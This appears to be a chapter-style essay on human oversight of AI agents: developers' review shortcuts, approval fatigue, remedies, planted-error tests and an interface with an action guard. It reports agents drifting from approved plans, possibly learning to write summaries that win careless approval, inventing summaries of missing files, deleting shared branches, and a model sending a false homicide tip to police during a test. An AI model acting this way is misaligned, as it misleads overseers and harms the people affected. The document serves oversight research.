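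Developers used four shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," after releasing a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

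Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They are probably right for small tasks, and the developers had deliberately kept tasks small, so it was reasonable not to watch the agents work. Not watching is less reasonable when agents run for hours. The sample was also unusual, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous resources. Developers with less time or experience may well find supervision harder.

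Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or connecting to outside services. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code may also not reveal what the agent did while writing it, such as opening a file of passwords.

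Warnings may not help much either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 against 43 per cent). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative.

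It also suggests that supervising agents is tiring even when they save work. Although 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, 63 per cent found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state. This leaves them least prepared to take over when it fails, which is when they are most needed.

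*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow. The overseer becomes tired and passive, approves more out of habit, and over time loses the skills needed to judge the work. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train or evaluate agents, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that people approve without much thought. Overseers then become even less careful, and the next round of training uses even less reliable approvals.

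The evidence becomes thinner towards the end of this chain, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential".

| Link in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve requests without examining them | Good: 86% of testers approved a planted dangerous command, and developers report the same habit |
| Attention falls as requests accumulate | Moderate: detection fell from 17% to 5% in one experiment |
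| Long use of agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them | Indirect: studies of students and doctors, and developers' own reports |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Uncertain: human feedback does train language models, but nobody has shown that permission clicks do |
| This training makes agents' plans easier to approve without thought | Conjecture, by analogy with sycophancy |
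| Overseers then become even less careful | Conjecture |

The slogan also combines two processes that work at different speeds. The testers' detection rate fell within a single session, which is too quick for a loss of skill, and it might recover after a night's sleep. If, over several years, caseworkers forget how to calculate an income, rest won't restore that skill.

Careless approval alone would weaken training but not make it favour bad actions. Suppose people approve 97 per cent of good actions and 86 per cent of bad ones. The difference of 11 percentage points still trains the system slightly towards good actions. If people approved only 10 per cent of bad actions, the difference would be 87 points. Training would favour bad actions only if bad plans that read well won more approvals than good plans that read badly. Research on fluent explanations makes this plausible, but testing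 it would require training agents on approvals from tired and rested overseers and comparing the results.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing. But they also cite the brain-activity study of 54 essay writers, which is weak evidence about people who supervise agents for a living. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt, though not by reading every prompt.

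Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem, but they argue that tired people don't read explanations and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule. Their argument holds for tools that give the overseer more to read. It applies less well to auto mode, which removes most of the prompts and did far better than the testers. However, auto mode helps by replacing the human overseer at most steps, so its success does little to show that human oversight can work.

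The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on human preferences relies on the same fallible judgement. The first answer is enough for today's systems. The third is weaker as a general claim, because developers can also train coding agents on objective results, such as whether a program passes its tests. No such test exists for whether a benefits decision is fair, so the third answer holds in that case.

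### Six groups of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six groups, which the benefits office might apply as follows:

- **Strategic friction** includes cognitive forcing, such as having caseworkers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- **Decision design** reserves attention for the steps that need it. The agent could read the applicant's file freely but would need approval to stop a payment, and it could present related changes together.
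- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs that people have stopped checking, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
- **Training and exercises** preserve skills. Caseworkers could decide some claims each week without the agent.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people who know the subject and gain nothing from approving. It also removes targets that reward speed.

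Some of these remedies conflict. Adding a question to every prompt would increase the burden that causes fatigue, so the office should first cut the number of prompts and then add friction to the few that remain. Monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If the office rewarded long review times, caseworkers could also game the monitoring by leaving requests open without reading them.

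Separating the roles of user and overseer would address a cause of the trouble, but it takes a second person's time, and agents appeal to employers largely because they save time. Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether the proposals improve oversight of agents. Breaks and rotation at least still work when the overseer is too tired to notice a problem.

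### Testing the overseer with planted errors

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", can also test these remedies. For an agent, this means occasionally showing the caseworker a request they should refuse. The request must be harmless if they approve it. Anthropic's vendor made its planted requests harmless by changing only the text on the screen, so no dangerous command ever ran.

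Suppose a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their detection rate p is 60 per cent, but 20 is a small number. An approximate 95 per cent range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.215

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 82 per cent, so the office can't tell whether this caseworker catches more than half of such errors. If a colleague catches 15 of 20, their range is about 56 to 94 per cent. The two ranges overlap so much that the office has no good reason to think the colleague is better.

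The office needs about 93 planted errors to estimate a detection rate near 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, and about 369 to estimate it to within 5 points. One caseworker who gets one planted error a day would take more than four months of working days to reach 93. If ten caseworkers each get 20 over four weeks, the office can estimate their overall rate to within about 7 points, though the real margin is somewhat wider because some caseworkers are consistently better than others. Planted errors are therefore much better for judging a procedure than an individual. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

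The result also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A caseworker who stops every request to pay €1 million may still approve a request based on a misread bonus. The office should include errors from its own records in the test and, as with planted drafts, some sound requests.

The same idea works on agents. The office could delete a document and ask the agent to summarise it. An agent that invents a summary instead of reporting that the file is missing will probably conceal other failures too.

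### Planning, interrupting and approving

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, is an attempt to build oversight into the agent's interface (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The agent turns a request into a plain-language list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. The user can then watch the agent work in its web browser, pause it at any time, take over the mouse and hand control back. The agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck.

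An "action guard" decides which actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as reversible, irreversible or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is reversible and goes ahead without approval, while the user has to approve a file upload because it is irreversible. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges each case.

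Mozannar and colleagues tested whether human help makes the agent more successful, using a second language model to simulate the human. On 162 questions that required web searches and work with files, the agent alone completed 30.3 per cent. With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task, it completed 51.9 per cent. The agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, and the simulated user had to supply the final answer in 18 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that an informed partner can help a lot with little effort. It doesn't show that a busy person would help equally well or stop a harmful action.

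Twelve people also tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments, but several saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Many preferred to let the agent work in the background, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose".

Participants' checks on the results ranged from reading all the code and screenshots to a quick glance. Through the interface, one participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website. The participant did nothing about it and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." However, the study was short and involved minor errands, and participants might have been stricter with their own money.

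Developers also want to concentrate on plans and turning points. Of 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 65 per cent wanted it to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. The deletion of the shared branches began with such a misunderstanding. The developer would have been much more likely to notice the misunderstanding in a plan to "delete 14 branches from the shared server" than in the command itself.

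But agents don't always follow their plans, so approving a plan isn't enough. Software could compare each action with the plan and send a person only the departures and the steps that can't be undone. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that the software passes on, d₁ the share that people catch when they see every request, and d₂ the share that they catch when they see only the selected ones. Selection improves oversight if

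s × d₂ > d₁

With Anthropic's figures of 89 per cent for s and 13.6 per cent for d₁, d₂ has to be above about 15 per cent. The testers reached 17 per cent early in their sessions, so people who were only that attentive would still do slightly better with selected requests. They would also have time to look into each one, and planted errors could test whether they use it.

Some harmful actions will get past both the software and the person. The damage then depends on how soon someone reads the record of what the agent did. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the company discovered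 this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had stopped the tip from reaching investigators. If a benefits agent wrongly stopped a payment and nobody noticed for 72 days, the applicant would lose more than two months' rent money.
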